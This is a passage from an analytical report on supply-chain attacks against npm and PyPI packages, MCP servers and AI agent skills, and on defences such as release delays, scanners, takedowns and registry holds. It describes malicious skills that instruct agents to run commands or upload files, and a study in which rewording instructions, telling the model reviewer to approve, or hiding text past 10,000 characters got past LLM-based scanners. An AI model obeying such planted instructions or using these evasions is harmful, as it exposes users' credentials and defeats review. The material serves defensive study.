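The number is small partly because attackers who can publish a malicious new MCP server and wait for installs have less need to steal an established one. The security company OX Security examined 542,207 components from July to October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports the company's finding that 82 percent, apparently of the MCP servers it flagged, were already malicious in the first version it saw.

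All three plugin and server updates also came through npm, where users can already set a delay. For plugins that an agent fetches straight from git, the closest to a timed case is the Paperclip campaign, and its 22 days are longer than any default delay in use.

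## What scanning and takedowns add

A waiting period does not detect bad releases by itself, and the Paperclip look-alike skills lasted as long as they did because nobody reported them. The exposure window of a bad release is the time it takes for somebody to detect it, for a report to reach the registry, and for the registry to withdraw it, but a better scanner can shorten only the detection time.

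### How the axios compromise came to light

Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, has about 100 million downloads a week. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how attackers took over the library in March 2026. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then held a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and access to the npm credentials.

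The attackers made two new versions of axios depend on a package called plain-crypto-js, whose install script downloaded a program for controlling the victim's machine. They put no harmful code in axios itself. Eighteen hours earlier, they had published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js, copied from a real encryption library.

Joe Desimone, who works at the security and search company Elastic, was one of the people who caught the attack. Desimone, in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes a tool built three days earlier that works in six steps:

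1. It checks the change feeds of npm and PyPI for new releases.
2. It keeps only releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
3. It downloads the old and new versions without installing them, so none of their code runs.
4. It compares the two and writes the differences to a report.
5. It gives the report to a language model, which looks for signs such as disguised code or unexpected network connections and answers "malicious" or "benign".
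6. If the answer is "malicious", it sends a message to a person on Slack.

The tool ran on a laptop and used a cheap, fast model because it had to judge dozens of releases an hour. Desimone wrote the model's instructions using one example, telnyx, a PyPI package that attackers had compromised that day, and concedes that they may fit that example too closely. The tool raised no false alarms over the weekend, partly because the instructions were to report only high-confidence cases. On Monday night it flagged axios.

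The timeline below combines the maintainer's account with two other sources. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) gives the first two times, and UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* reports the first infection, which the security company Huntress saw on a machine it monitors.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 23:59 | Attackers publish the harmful plain-crypto-js |
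| 31 March, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags it |
| 00:21 | Attackers publish axios 1.14.1 |
| 89 seconds later | First known infection |
| About 01:00 | Attackers publish axios 0.30.4; outsiders first detect the attack |
| 01:38 | An axios collaborator contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both axios versions |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

The first bad version of axios was available for 174 minutes. About 39 minutes passed before outsiders noticed it, and another 38 before the collaborator contacted npm. The remaining 97 minutes passed after npm received the report. Endor Labs gives a longer total of about three and a half hours. A two-hour delay would have ended at 02:21, almost an hour before the removal, but a one-day delay would have kept the release out.

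Reporting the attack was difficult. Users posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Desimone's email to npm's security address bounced, and npm's security portal returned an error, so Desimone asked on X for help from a human.

Socket's scanner flagged plain-crypto-js about 15 minutes before axios depended on it, but npm kept distributing the package for more than three hours. Socket sells a tool that blocks packages it has flagged, so its customers were probably safe, but everyone else depended on npm to act. Even if npm had removed axios six minutes after publication, the time Socket's scanner took, one machine would already have installed it, 89 seconds after publication.

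Desimone's tool also watches only a small part of what agents install. It covers 15,000 packages, while npm alone has more than 3 million. Focusing on popular packages makes sense because attackers want to reach many machines, and the tool caught an unknown package through its effect on a famous one. But it would probably not watch an MCP server with a few hundred users, and skills hosted only on GitHub don't appear in either change feed.

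A recent change in npm 12 would have blocked the axios payload without detecting it. npm now skips the install scripts of dependencies unless the project has approved them, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026). That wouldn't stop a compromised MCP server such as dforge-mcp, whose harmful code ran when somebody started the server.

### What ClawHub checks

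ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, began screening skills after attackers had already uploaded many malicious ones. In early February 2026, Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills in a campaign it named ClawHavoc, and Bitdefender reported that about 17 percent of the skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, also reported hundreds of malicious skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal check published skills.

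According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub now combines four sources of evidence:

- SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA
- A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent that looks for weaknesses in a skill's instructions
- VirusTotal, mainly for files that antivirus companies already know
- ClawScan, ClawHub's own review, which weighs the other findings

ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description and requested permissions match what it contains. A skill that publishes blog posts needs the blog's password, so ClawScan doesn't treat a request for it as malicious. OpenClaw warns that passing the scan doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

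Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, looked for skills that this screening had missed between February and May 2026, before NVIDIA's scanner was added, and found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered programs that steal passwords from Macs. Both used the same trick as the original campaign, a "prerequisite" that sends the agent to a web page with a command to run. ClawHub's audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills had used this trick in February.

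The third skill, omnicogg, hid its harmful command at the start of a file followed by 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* disclosed the harmful command in March, after more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks. In mid-May, at least six weeks later, VirusTotal still rated the skill clean and anyone could still download it. A longer delay or a better scanner at JFrog wouldn't have helped much, because the skill had not been withdrawn.

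The other two skills exploited agents for money. One sent users to financial products through its publisher's affiliate links, and the other pooled agents' cryptocurrency to drive up the price of a token. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Unit 42 found only five malicious skills in a marketplace with tens of thousands, but it didn't estimate how many it had missed. All five were malicious from the start, so they test the marketplace's screening but don't show how long a harmful update to a trusted skill would stay available.

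ClawHub is stricter than some competitors. Several directories don't scan, including SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files. Cursor's marketplace relies on a person reviewing each update.

### How accurate the scanners are

In the most detailed test, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They first reviewed the real-world examples by hand because some of the original labels were wrong. The table shows some of the results. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 are the language models the scanners used.

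| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 seconds |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% | 1 second |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 21 seconds |
| A.I.G with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 110 seconds |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 69 seconds |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 78 seconds |

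ClawHub's rules now serve only as background for ClawScan, so their poor result doesn't reflect the marketplace's whole screening. The language-model scanners did much better than fixed rules, and skill-vetter, which no marketplace in the study used, did best overall.

Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, did worse in other tests. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that it caught 92.7 percent of malicious skills but also flagged 1,465 of 4,000 harmless ones, or 37 percent. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 85 percent and flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills. Part of the gap comes from different thresholds, since Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked only if the scanner rated a finding as high or critical.

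VirusTotal is one of the more cautious scanners. *MalSkillBench* found that it flagged 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills and only 21.6 percent of the malicious ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, tested rule-based scanners and a simple word-frequency classifier on skills from sources that the classifier wasn't trained on. None of these tools combined a high catch rate with few false alarms.

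Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the skills.sh directory. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 (72 percent) were flagged by only one. Blocking every flagged skill would therefore remove nearly a third of the directory.

False alarms matter so much because malicious skills are probably rare. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, about 0.16 percent, but when they reviewed the 157 themselves, they agreed with only 95. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, and scans them all with skill-vetter at the accuracy in the table. The scanner would catch 149 of the 160 but also flag about 6,290 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 43 would be real.

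Some estimates are higher. In *Trust No Skill*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared the declared and actual behavior of 49,943 OpenClaw skills. They found a mismatch in 80 percent, mostly because developers were careless, and judged that 5 percent combined several suspicious steps and needed a security review. If 5 percent of skills were malicious, a little under half of skill-vetter's alarms would be correct. But Wu and colleagues didn't confirm that those skills were attacks, so the 5 percent figure is best read as an upper guess.

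Harmful updates are presumably even rarer among established plugins, which would make false alarms an even bigger problem. But a scanner can compare an update with the previous version, as Desimone's tool does. The benchmarks test a harder task, because they provide no earlier version of each skill. A sentence that looks harmless in a new skill might stand out if it were the only change in a release.

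### Why plain language is harder to judge

A scanner can look for the code a harmful program needs, such as code that opens a password file and connects to a server. A skill can do the same harm with an ordinary sentence. Yang and colleagues describe a spreadsheet-summarising skill whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The same sentence would be fine in a skill meant to send files to a validation service. Whether the step is theft depends on what the user wanted and who owns the address, and a scanner might not be able to tell either from the text.

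Most attacks in one test collection are written in natural language. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5 percent of the malicious skills in that collection with rules alone and 96.8 percent with a language model. The detection rate of NVIDIA's scanner rose from 11.8 to 64.5 percent.

Scanners that use language models interpret instructions better than rule-based scanners, but they also have to judge whether the instructions are acceptable. In about three quarters of the misses by model-assisted scanners that Yang and colleagues examined, the scanner had detected the harmful step but dismissed it or rated it too mild to block. Scanners also commonly block harmless skills. For example, one blocked a skill that makes phone calls on the user's behalf because it sent an access key back to the company that issued it, which is a normal part of logging in.

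Attackers can exploit this uncertainty by rewording their instructions. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, built a local copy of ClawHub's checks as they stood in the spring, with fixed rules, a model review and VirusTotal. They took 47 real skills that passed every check and added one malicious instruction at a time, producing 94 harmful variants. The checks rated every variant suspicious or malicious, and about 32 percent were rated suspicious. ClawHub blocked only skills rated malicious and left suspicious ones available with a warning.

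Saha and colleagues then tried four ways to disguise the instructions.

| Method | Variants that avoided a block |
|---|---|
| No disguise | About 32% |
| Text telling the model reviewer to approve the skill | 36.5% |
| Presenting the harmful steps as a checklist for finishing the task | 66.3% |
| Replacing suspicious words with routine business language | 73.9% |
| Placing the instruction after the first 10,000 characters | 100% |

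Arguing with the reviewer barely helped, while polite rewording more than doubled the number that got through. The last method worked because the reviewer read only the first 10,000 characters, and omnicogg's filler shows that attackers had already thought of something similar. This method is the easiest to stop, because the reviewer can read the whole file, but rewording has no such simple fix. Saha and colleagues note that ClawHub's real checks may behave differently from their copy, and ClawHub has added scanners since.

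They also found ways to make a harmful skill more popular. In one test, adding a short string of words to a skill's text put it in the top ten search results 80 percent of the time. Agents choosing between two equivalent skills picked the one with a boastful description in 77.6 percent of trials. A harmful skill that passes the checks could therefore collect installs quickly, before anyone withdraws it.

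Some harmful text isn't in the skill when the scanner reads it. The affiliate skill that Unit 42 found downloaded its list of financial products from the publisher's website every time somebody used it. A scan of the release can at best flag the download as suspicious. A release-age delay doesn't help, because the publisher can change the list at any time without a new release.

Package registries have been closing similar gaps. Trent reports that since July 2026 PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before that change, an attacker with a stolen token could add a harmful file to a version that scanners had checked long before.

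### What a takedown reaches

When a registry withdraws a bad release, package managers go back to installing an older version. After the axios attack, npm deleted the two bad versions. According to Endor Labs, it also replaced plain-crypto-js with a harmless placeholder so that nobody could install the malware under that name.

npm's removal of the bad versions didn't affect machines that had already installed them. On a Mac, the malware contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for commands, and it would have continued after the removal for as long as the server answered. It was also hard to find, because the install script deleted itself and restored the package's description file from the harmless earlier version, so the folder looked like an ordinary copy of an encryption library. Socket therefore advised developers to search their lock files, which still name the bad versions.

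Copies of malware can also remain inside other packages. Socket found two npm packages derived from OpenClaw that contained the same malware, probably because their publishers had built them while axios 1.14.1 was the newest version. Removing that version from npm didn't remove the malware from either package. Mirrors and download proxies also keep copies, as shown by the Go modules that remained available after their GitHub repositories were gone.

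Whether a takedown affects copies already installed depends on the program that installed them. Some of these programs check a list of withdrawn items and remove any that are installed.

| Service | New installs | Copies already installed |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Stop when npm removes the version | Stay until the user removes them |
| PyPI | Stop when PyPI quarantines or deletes the release | Stay until the user removes them |
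| VS Code | Stop when Microsoft removes the extension | VS Code uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has listed as malicious |
| Claude Code | Stop when the marketplace drops the plugin | Claude Code can uninstall them |
| ClawHub | Stop when ClawHub hides, quarantines or revokes the listing | OpenClaw describes no automatic removal |

The evidence for Claude Code is weak. An unofficial April 2026 repost of its source code, *source dump of claude code*, includes a routine that uninstalls plugins missing from their marketplace, apparently only if the marketplace has turned it on. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* covers holds on ClawHub listings and bans on publishers but doesn't mention skills people have already installed.

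Skills are also harder to withdraw because the listing and the files are often stored in different places. If Vercel alone had acted in the Paperclip case, anyone with the GitHub address could still have installed the skills.

A blocklist works best as a complement to a release-age rule. Machines that waited don't have the malicious release installed, and the blocklist lets the others remove it automatically. But after credential-stealing malware has run, removing it isn't enough, and the owner still has to replace every password and key that the machine could read.

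### Inspection instead of waiting

Sonatype, which sells software security tools, argues that developers should rely on inspection and treat waiting as a backup. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* describes a delay as a bet that somebody else will find the problem in time. A package isn't safe merely because it is 30 days old, and a blanket wait holds back urgent fixes along with malware. Sonatype recommends analysing each new release for unusual behaviour, holding suspicious ones for review and letting the rest through.

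Sonatype sells a product that does this, Sonatype Firewall, so it benefits if customers think waiting is inadequate. Its argument may still be right, and Sonatype accepts that a short minimum age is a reasonable safety net. Datadog also sells security scanning but recommends a delay of a week, or at least a day, in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). It points out that rule-based scanners miss any attack for which nobody has written a rule.

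The main reply to Sonatype is that users have to wait while a release is inspected. The model-assisted scanners in Yang and colleagues' test averaged between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes per skill, before any person looked at the result. The first axios infection took 89 seconds. According to Datadog, half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Sonatype's own product has to hold a release while checking it, which amounts to a short, variable delay.

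Sonatype would immediately let through releases that look normal to the scanner, while a minimum release age holds every release for a day or a week. The wait helps most when scanners miss a lot, and the best scanner in Yang and colleagues' test missed 7 percent. Attackers can get past scanners more often than average, because several of these scanners are open source and an attacker can reword a skill until it passes. During the wait, a different scanner may flag the release, or a person may report it.

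For packages, a one-day wait seems a better first step than buying a scanner, since it is free and already benefits from public scanning by companies such as Socket. The case for inspection is stronger for skills, because public scanning is patchier and a bad skill can outlast any reasonable delay. Inspection also helps against dormant payloads, because a scanner may recognise them on the first day without running the code. In Desimone's test, the model correctly classified the telnyx release as malicious from the changed text alone, although the attackers had hidden part of their program inside audio files.

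## Who finds a bad release when most users wait

Measurements of how quickly registries withdraw compromised releases come from years when most machines installed new versions immediately. As default delays like pnpm's and Dependabot's spread, fewer people will run a release in its first days. This hardly matters if scanners find most attacks by themselves, but if people usually find them by getting hacked, a delay will protect each user less as more users adopt it.

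### The free-riding objection

Paterson makes the best-known case against the rule in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. The argument has four steps:

1. A delay protects the people who wait because somebody else discovers the bad release first.
2. Those other people discover it by installing it and getting hacked.
3. They never agreed to be testers. Most of them just haven't set up a delay.
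4. A rule that depends on harm to others is neither fair nor sustainable as standard advice for everyone.

The third step is hard to dispute. In March 2026, somebody who ran `pip install litellm` on the morning of the bad release was unlucky and hadn't chosen to go first. In a discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* on the programming forum Lobsters, Paterson objected most to companies that wait two weeks to adopt a package like LiteLLM while individuals install it immediately.

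The fourth step is weaker. A reader of Brockmeier's article replied that the same reasoning would condemn stable releases, whose users also wait while other people run into the new bugs. The comparison makes waiting look a little better than it is, because a bug may waste an early user's afternoon, while a credential thief can take over every account they have. But the people who wait don't cause that harm, since the attacker would have hit the early installers anyway. One Lobsters commenter who installs releases quickly prefers that others delay, because attackers earn less when an attack reaches fewer machines and should then attack less often.

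So the objection depends mainly on the second step, that someone has to get hacked before a bad release comes to light. If that is false, everyone could wait without free-riding on a victim.

### Scanners and victims

Woodruff, whose post started the debate, accepted on Lobsters that users who wait are free-riding, but said they are free-riding on security companies. These companies have a financial reason to find malware as fast as possible. Woodruff said that scanning companies had detected the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. People did get hacked in both, but in Woodruff's view the discovery didn't depend on the victims.

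LiteLLM is a poor example of a scanner catching a bad release. PyPI's first report apparently came from a FutureSearch engineer, who noticed the malware only because a bug in it froze the engineer's laptop. The XZ Utils backdoor was also found by a user, not a scanner.

Other cases support Woodruff better. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious package behind the axios attack before any version of axios depended on it, but npm was slow to act. Researchers detected the harmful Tensorlake release in about 11 minutes. The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying that a delay handles attacks with "a malicious version that ships, spreads, and gets caught quickly".

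Woodruff has also been more cautious about scanners. In the Lobsters discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Woodruff described the rule as a test of security companies' claim that they can detect compromised packages before they harm anyone. Much of the malware on PyPI was crude at the time, and Woodruff thought scanners might become less accurate as attackers improved.

The evidence therefore shows that scanners can find attacks on popular packages without relying on victims, sometimes within minutes, but not that they would have found most such attacks this way. The removal times in the earlier counts can't answer that question because both scanners and early installers were active in every case. Separating their effects would require comparing periods or packages in which different shares of users waited.

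### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much depends on the split. Suppose scanners find a bad release at a rate of *s* per hour. Early installers add *u* × *a*, where *a* is the share of users who install at once and *u* is the rate at which they would find it if everybody did. If the registry withdraws the release as soon as anyone finds it, the probability that it survives a delay of *d* hours is

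exp(−(*s* + *ua*)*d*)

The example below uses illustrative rates of *s* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.15. Nobody has measured the real ones. On average, scanners alone would take 20 hours to find the bad release, while scanners and users together would take five if everybody installed it immediately.

| Who installs at once | Survives 6 hours | Survives 24 hours | Survives 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | Under 1% | Near zero |
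| One user in ten | 68% | 21% | About 1% |
| Nobody | 74% | 30% | About 3% |

Short delays lose the most effectiveness when everyone adopts them. A six-hour wait avoids 70 percent of bad releases if everyone else installs at once, but only 26 percent if everyone waits. A three-day wait still avoids about 97 percent if everyone waits.

In the model, there is a limit to how much users would have to lengthen the delay as others copied them, though some people worry that they would have to keep lengthening it. If everyone else switches from installing at once to waiting, the detection rate falls by a factor of (*s* + *u*) / *s*, which is four here, so a delay four times as long restores the original protection. The smaller the scanners' share of the original detection rate, the longer the delay has to be.

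The total number of victims also falls as more users adopt the rule, even though it protects each waiting user less. With a 72-hour delay, if one user in ten installs at once, all of those users and a few who waited get the bad release, about 11 percent of users in total. If everyone waits, 3 percent get it.

Real attacks provide a rough check on the model. With everyone installing at once, it predicts that half of bad releases disappear within about 3.5 hours, close to the 3.1 hours in Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases. But it also predicts that fewer than 1 percent last a day, and 12 percent of the real ones did. The model underestimates this share because it treats every attack as equally easy to find, when some crash laptops and others do nothing anybody would notice.

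For an attack that scanners can't recognise, *s* is zero. If everyone also waits, the formula gives the bad release a survival probability of exp(0), or 100 percent, for any delay. Every user then installs it when the wait ends, so the delay only postpones the harm. If one attack in ten were like this, a universal three-day wait would let through about 12 percent of bad releases instead of 3 percent.

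When a bad release carries a dormant payload, users who install it early see nothing wrong and add almost nothing to the detection rate, so the result is close to having no early installers.

### Volunteers and decoys

Asking for volunteers is the simplest way to keep some users installing releases early without relying on people who don't know they are taking a risk. Brockmeier reports Woodruff's argument that some people will always want the newest version and that being the canary is "their prerogative". Debian's unstable branch relies on such volunteers, and one of Brockmeier's readers who runs it accepts being called a willing beta tester.

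Volunteers help only if they have something to observe and little to lose. A commenter on *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* suggested running a project's automated tests against the newest versions of its dependencies, in an environment with almost no secrets and only short-lived credentials. This would catch ordinary incompatibilities early and let someone watch what a new release does when it runs. A project could do this today while still delaying updates in its real builds.

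Security companies could also run decoys, machines that install every release immediately and exist only to be attacked. Another commenter on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* expected these companies to set the clocks forward on such machines, so that they appear to have waited a long time before installing. A dormant payload set to start on the fifth day would then run immediately.

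Attackers can respond by getting the time from an outside server and checking for signs that the machine is a decoy. Decoys would probably work less well for agent skills, because a harmful instruction in a skill does nothing until an agent uses the skill. A decoy would therefore need an agent that performs believable tasks with believable credentials, which takes more resources than installing a package and watching its network traffic.

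In the model, volunteers and decoys both raise the detection rate without adding unwilling victims. Decoys are more useful for obscure plugins, because a plugin with 200 users may have no volunteers.

### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout delivers a release to a few users at a time, rather than to everyone after the same three-day wait, so the first users can report problems before the rest have it. Any user could be among the first. Some users stagger their updates by accident, as when one developer updates on the 12th of each month and another on the 20th.

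The table uses the same illustrative rates to show when spreading out installs helps. Installs are spread evenly over 48 hours, and early installers count towards detection as soon as they have the release. Each figure is the average share of users who install the bad release before somebody finds it.

| Policy | Scanners work (*s* = 0.05) | Scanners see nothing (*s* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone installs at once | 100% | 100% |
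| Everyone waits 72 hours, then installs | 3% | 100% |
| Installs spread over 48 hours | 26% | 46% |
| Everyone waits 24 hours, then installs spread over 48 hours | 8% | 46% |

A plain delay is the best policy in the table if scanners work, but it doesn't help if they don't. Waiting a day and then spreading the updates over two more protects slightly less if scanners work and halves the damage if they don't. That seems the better choice for anyone who can't be sure about the scanners, and OpenClaw does a version of it by combining a delay with a random offset. The figures in the last column depend on victims noticing the attack, though, so they don't apply to malware that steals credentials unnoticed.

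One of the best-documented attempts to design a staged rollout for plugins comes from WordPress, the website software. In 2025, matt proposed it in *Phased releases and roll-outs of plugins*, a ticket on WordPress.org's development tracker. Apple already releases app updates in fixed steps over seven days, and Google lets app developers choose the steps.

The developer dd32 proposed deciding which sites update first by hashing each site's address together with the plugin's name and version into a number from 0 to 100. A site with the number 4 would join when the rollout reached 5 percent. A shop might get 4 for version 2.0 of a contact form plugin and 78 for version 2.1. Hashing only the address would be easy, but a site's number would never change, so the same sites would test every plugin for everybody else.

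Sites check for updates twice a day and may install them hours later, which complicates the seemingly simpler approach of counting installs and pausing after the first few thousand. dd32 warned that by the time 5,000 sites had installed a release, another 50,000 might be waiting to do so.

The harder problem was getting bug reports from the sites that updated first. Suppose 5 percent of sites have the update, a bug affects a tenth of them, and one in ten affected owners reports it. Reports would then come from 0.05 percent of all sites, which is 500 reports for a plugin with a million installs and five for a plugin with 10,000. dd32 wrote that early updates are no use as a warning if nobody is watching for problems, and most plugin authors had only a support forum to watch.

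These figures are for visible bugs. Owners are much less likely to report a backdoor that leaves the site working normally, and a password stolen through it may turn up elsewhere weeks later.

WordPress.org first built something more modest. On 31 July, *Changeset 14503* (dd32, 2025) added an option that delays automatic updates by 24 hours but lets anyone who clicks the update button have the release immediately. The people who click test the release for everyone else, and they are at least present to notice a problem. But there are few of them, since dd32 estimated that about 99 percent of the updates the feature would affect were automatic.

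The staged rollout option also did little against a stolen account, because the plugin's author chose it separately for each release and an attacker with the author's password would not choose it. A staged rollout protects users from attackers only if somebody other than the publisher controls the pace.

### Holding releases at the registry

Paterson's own remedy is to stop treating publication and distribution as one act. An author would send a release to the registry, which would wait some days before offering it to the public. Paterson calls this an upload queue. It is a central hold, a delay that applies to every user whatever their settings. During the hold the registry could:

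- run its own checks and give outside scanners access, with credit to any company that finds something
- show the public exactly what changed
- let volunteers install the release deliberately
- tell all the project's maintainers that a release is waiting

Holding each new release in a queue and notifying its maintainers might stop the most attacks for the least money. In a typical compromise, the real maintainers never meant to publish anything, so a message that version 2.4.1 had entered the queue would alert them while they could still cancel it. A stolen publishing password would also be less useful, since an attacker could no longer use it to put code on other people's machines within seconds.

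On Lobsters, a commenter on *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* argued that a universal client-side delay has the same effect as a central hold, because only scanners would look at a release in its first days. But a central hold also protects someone who runs `npx` in the wrong folder, who would still get a minute-old release under client-side delays.

Woodruff agrees that a queue is the more correct design but thinks it is much harder to introduce. Registries would have to decide who may skip it, which takes code, staff and agreed procedures that PyPI, for one, isn't set up to provide quickly. Paterson replied that most of the cost is in switching and that Debian has managed on a small budget for decades. Paterson also suggested that registries charge companies for a faster review, which would shorten the wait but keep the automated checks.

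A hold also delays people who publish several packages that depend on each other. One of Brockmeier's readers described adding a feature to a small library so they could use it in another project the same day. If four packages each need the one before, and each has to wait a day, the last author in the chain starts work three days late. Letting a developer request one exact new version by name would solve this without exposing everyone who only runs routine updates.

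Paterson runs into the same problem in Soapstones, a side project that is a public store of instructions AI agents write for each other. The plan is to put each upload through two queues, one where moderators check it for attacks and one where the owner of the agent that wrote it checks it for secrets such as access keys. Paterson rejects the alternative of asking the agents to be careful with recent uploads.

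#### Debian and gem.coop

Debian holds a package in unstable for 2 to 10 days before it can move to testing, and volunteers' bug reports can block it for longer. According to Debian, a package doesn't move while it has a release-critical bug that the version in testing lacks. A release manager can also override the rules or remove a package by hand.

The hold still misses attacks that nobody notices in 10 days, such as the one on XZ Utils. Woodruff pointed out another advantage of Debian that a registry like npm can't easily copy. Only a known group of people can upload to Debian, while anybody can publish on npm or PyPI, so attackers have far more passwords to steal on those registries.

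gem.coop (2026), a community-run server for Ruby packages (called gems), introduced a 48-hour hold on 28 January. Users switch to it by changing one web address in their project's configuration, and the server then hides any gem younger than 48 hours. It refreshes at least once an hour, so a gem may take up to 49 hours to appear. A developer who needs an urgent fix can fetch that one gem from the normal address.

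gem.coop answers the "what if everyone waits" worry as Woodruff does: security companies would still scan the newest gems. It also credits Woodruff with showing that 48 hours would have avoided almost all the significant attacks of the previous 18 months, which goes too far, because Woodruff's counts were for 7 and 14 days.

The server applies the delay, but this isn't a full central hold because the normal address still offers every new gem immediately. People who don't know about the slower address remain the early installers, so Paterson's objection still applies. gem.coop later added the delay to every namespace, its term for a publisher's own area, but kept the feature on its beta site while it fixed reported problems.

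#### WordPress.org

WordPress.org runs the largest central hold for plugins. Its directory has about 78,000 plugins and themes. Until June 2026, it distributed each new release as soon as the developer published it. Reviewers checked new plugins before listing them but didn't check updates, so an attacker could avoid review by buying or taking over a plugin that had already passed. Somebody had recently done this with a group called Essential Plugins.

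On 5 June 2026 WordPress.org began to hold every release for up to 24 hours. *Protect The Shire* (2026), which announced the change, says that an AI system nicknamed Gandalf does part of the reviewing during the hold. The announcement describes the 24 hours as temporary and predicts that the wait could shrink to minutes as the reviews improve.

The wait before releases reached the update system did shrink. Rafaela (2026), in *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*, found that the daily median was between 24.2 and 24.5 hours from 7 to 15 July, and between 6.6 and 6.8 hours from 16 July onward. By September, WordPress.org described the hold as six hours long. Rafaela works for Patchstack, which sells protection against plugin vulnerabilities, and mainly criticises the hold for delaying security fixes as long as other releases.

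The first clear test came on 28 July, when somebody added a backdoor to Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a plugin with about 20,000 installs. The backdoor would have let an attacker take over a site with a single request. The security company Wordfence caught it about two hours later, and WordPress.org closed the plugin 26 minutes after Wordfence's warning. According to *Automated security review for plugin releases* (2026), a post on the Plugins Team's blog, the automated review had also given the release a high risk score, and no site received it through the update system.

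WordPress sites check for updates about twice a day, so with immediate distribution, roughly a fifth of the sites with automatic updates would have installed the backdoor in those two and a half hours. For this plugin, that is at most about 4,000 sites. Rafaela cautions that this is a single case, and that WordPress.org might have limited the damage by acting quickly even without a hold.

The incident also exposed a weakness. The review had flagged the release, but a high score didn't stop distribution, so the outcome depended on a person responding before the six hours ran out. On 9 September WordPress.org changed this, and the system now works as follows:

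1. The developer publishes a release, and the hold begins.
2. Several AI models and Jetpack Scan, a malware scanner, examine what changed.
3. The system compares their results and gives each finding a risk score.
4. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the release at once and emails everyone who can publish the plugin. The block doesn't end when the six hours do.
5. Otherwise the release goes out when the hold ends.

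Sites keep the previous version while a release is blocked. The developer can publish a corrected release, which starts its own hold and review. *Automated Security Review*, the handbook page for developers, explains that accidental vulnerabilities can score as high as malware. Developers can appeal by replying to the email, but publishing a corrected release is almost always faster.

The email does part of what Paterson wanted from a queue, since a maintainer may learn from it that somebody else is publishing under their name. But WordPress.org sends it only when it blocks a release, and the email lists the file and line behind each finding. A dishonest new owner, like the buyer of Essential Plugins, could use that list to rewrite those lines until the score fell below the threshold. It would probably be safer to send every maintainer a short notice of every release and to give fewer details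 about suspected malware.

A six-hour hold would be a poor choice if WordPress.org relied on outsiders to find bad releases, since in the illustrative model 74 percent of them are still undetected after everyone waits six hours. It makes more sense when the registry reviews each release before the hold ends, because the number of bad releases that get through then depends mostly on what the review misses. Cutting the hold to minutes would leave no time for a company like Wordfence to notice what the review had missed.

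A central hold covers only the registry's own update system. Rafaela found that the hold applies to the update button, but deleting a plugin and reinstalling it fetched the newest version immediately. Commercial plugins often update from their developers' own servers. Search Engine Journal's *When The Wordpress Plugin Update Is The Security Risk* reports that some downloads of one such plugin, Rank Math SEO PRO version 3.0.123, contained malware for just over 11 hours in October 2026. The free version on WordPress.org was unaffected.

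A delay on the user's side might have failed there too. Version 3.0.123 had been available since 7 October, and the harmful copies appeared on 15 October under the same number. A site that counted seven days from the version's first appearance would have accepted them.

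## What waiting costs when an update fixes a security hole

A rule that holds back compromised releases for three days delays security fixes by the same amount. The fix is public during that time, so anyone can compare the new version with the old one and work out which hole it closed. In an article by ReversingLabs, a company that sells software security tools, John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, warns that a new version may contain a fix that people need immediately.

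### The trade-off as an inequality

Whether to wait depends on which danger is greater for the release in question. Five quantities matter:

- *c*, the chance that the release is compromised
- *a*, the share of such attacks that the delay avoids, which is 1 − *S*(*d*)
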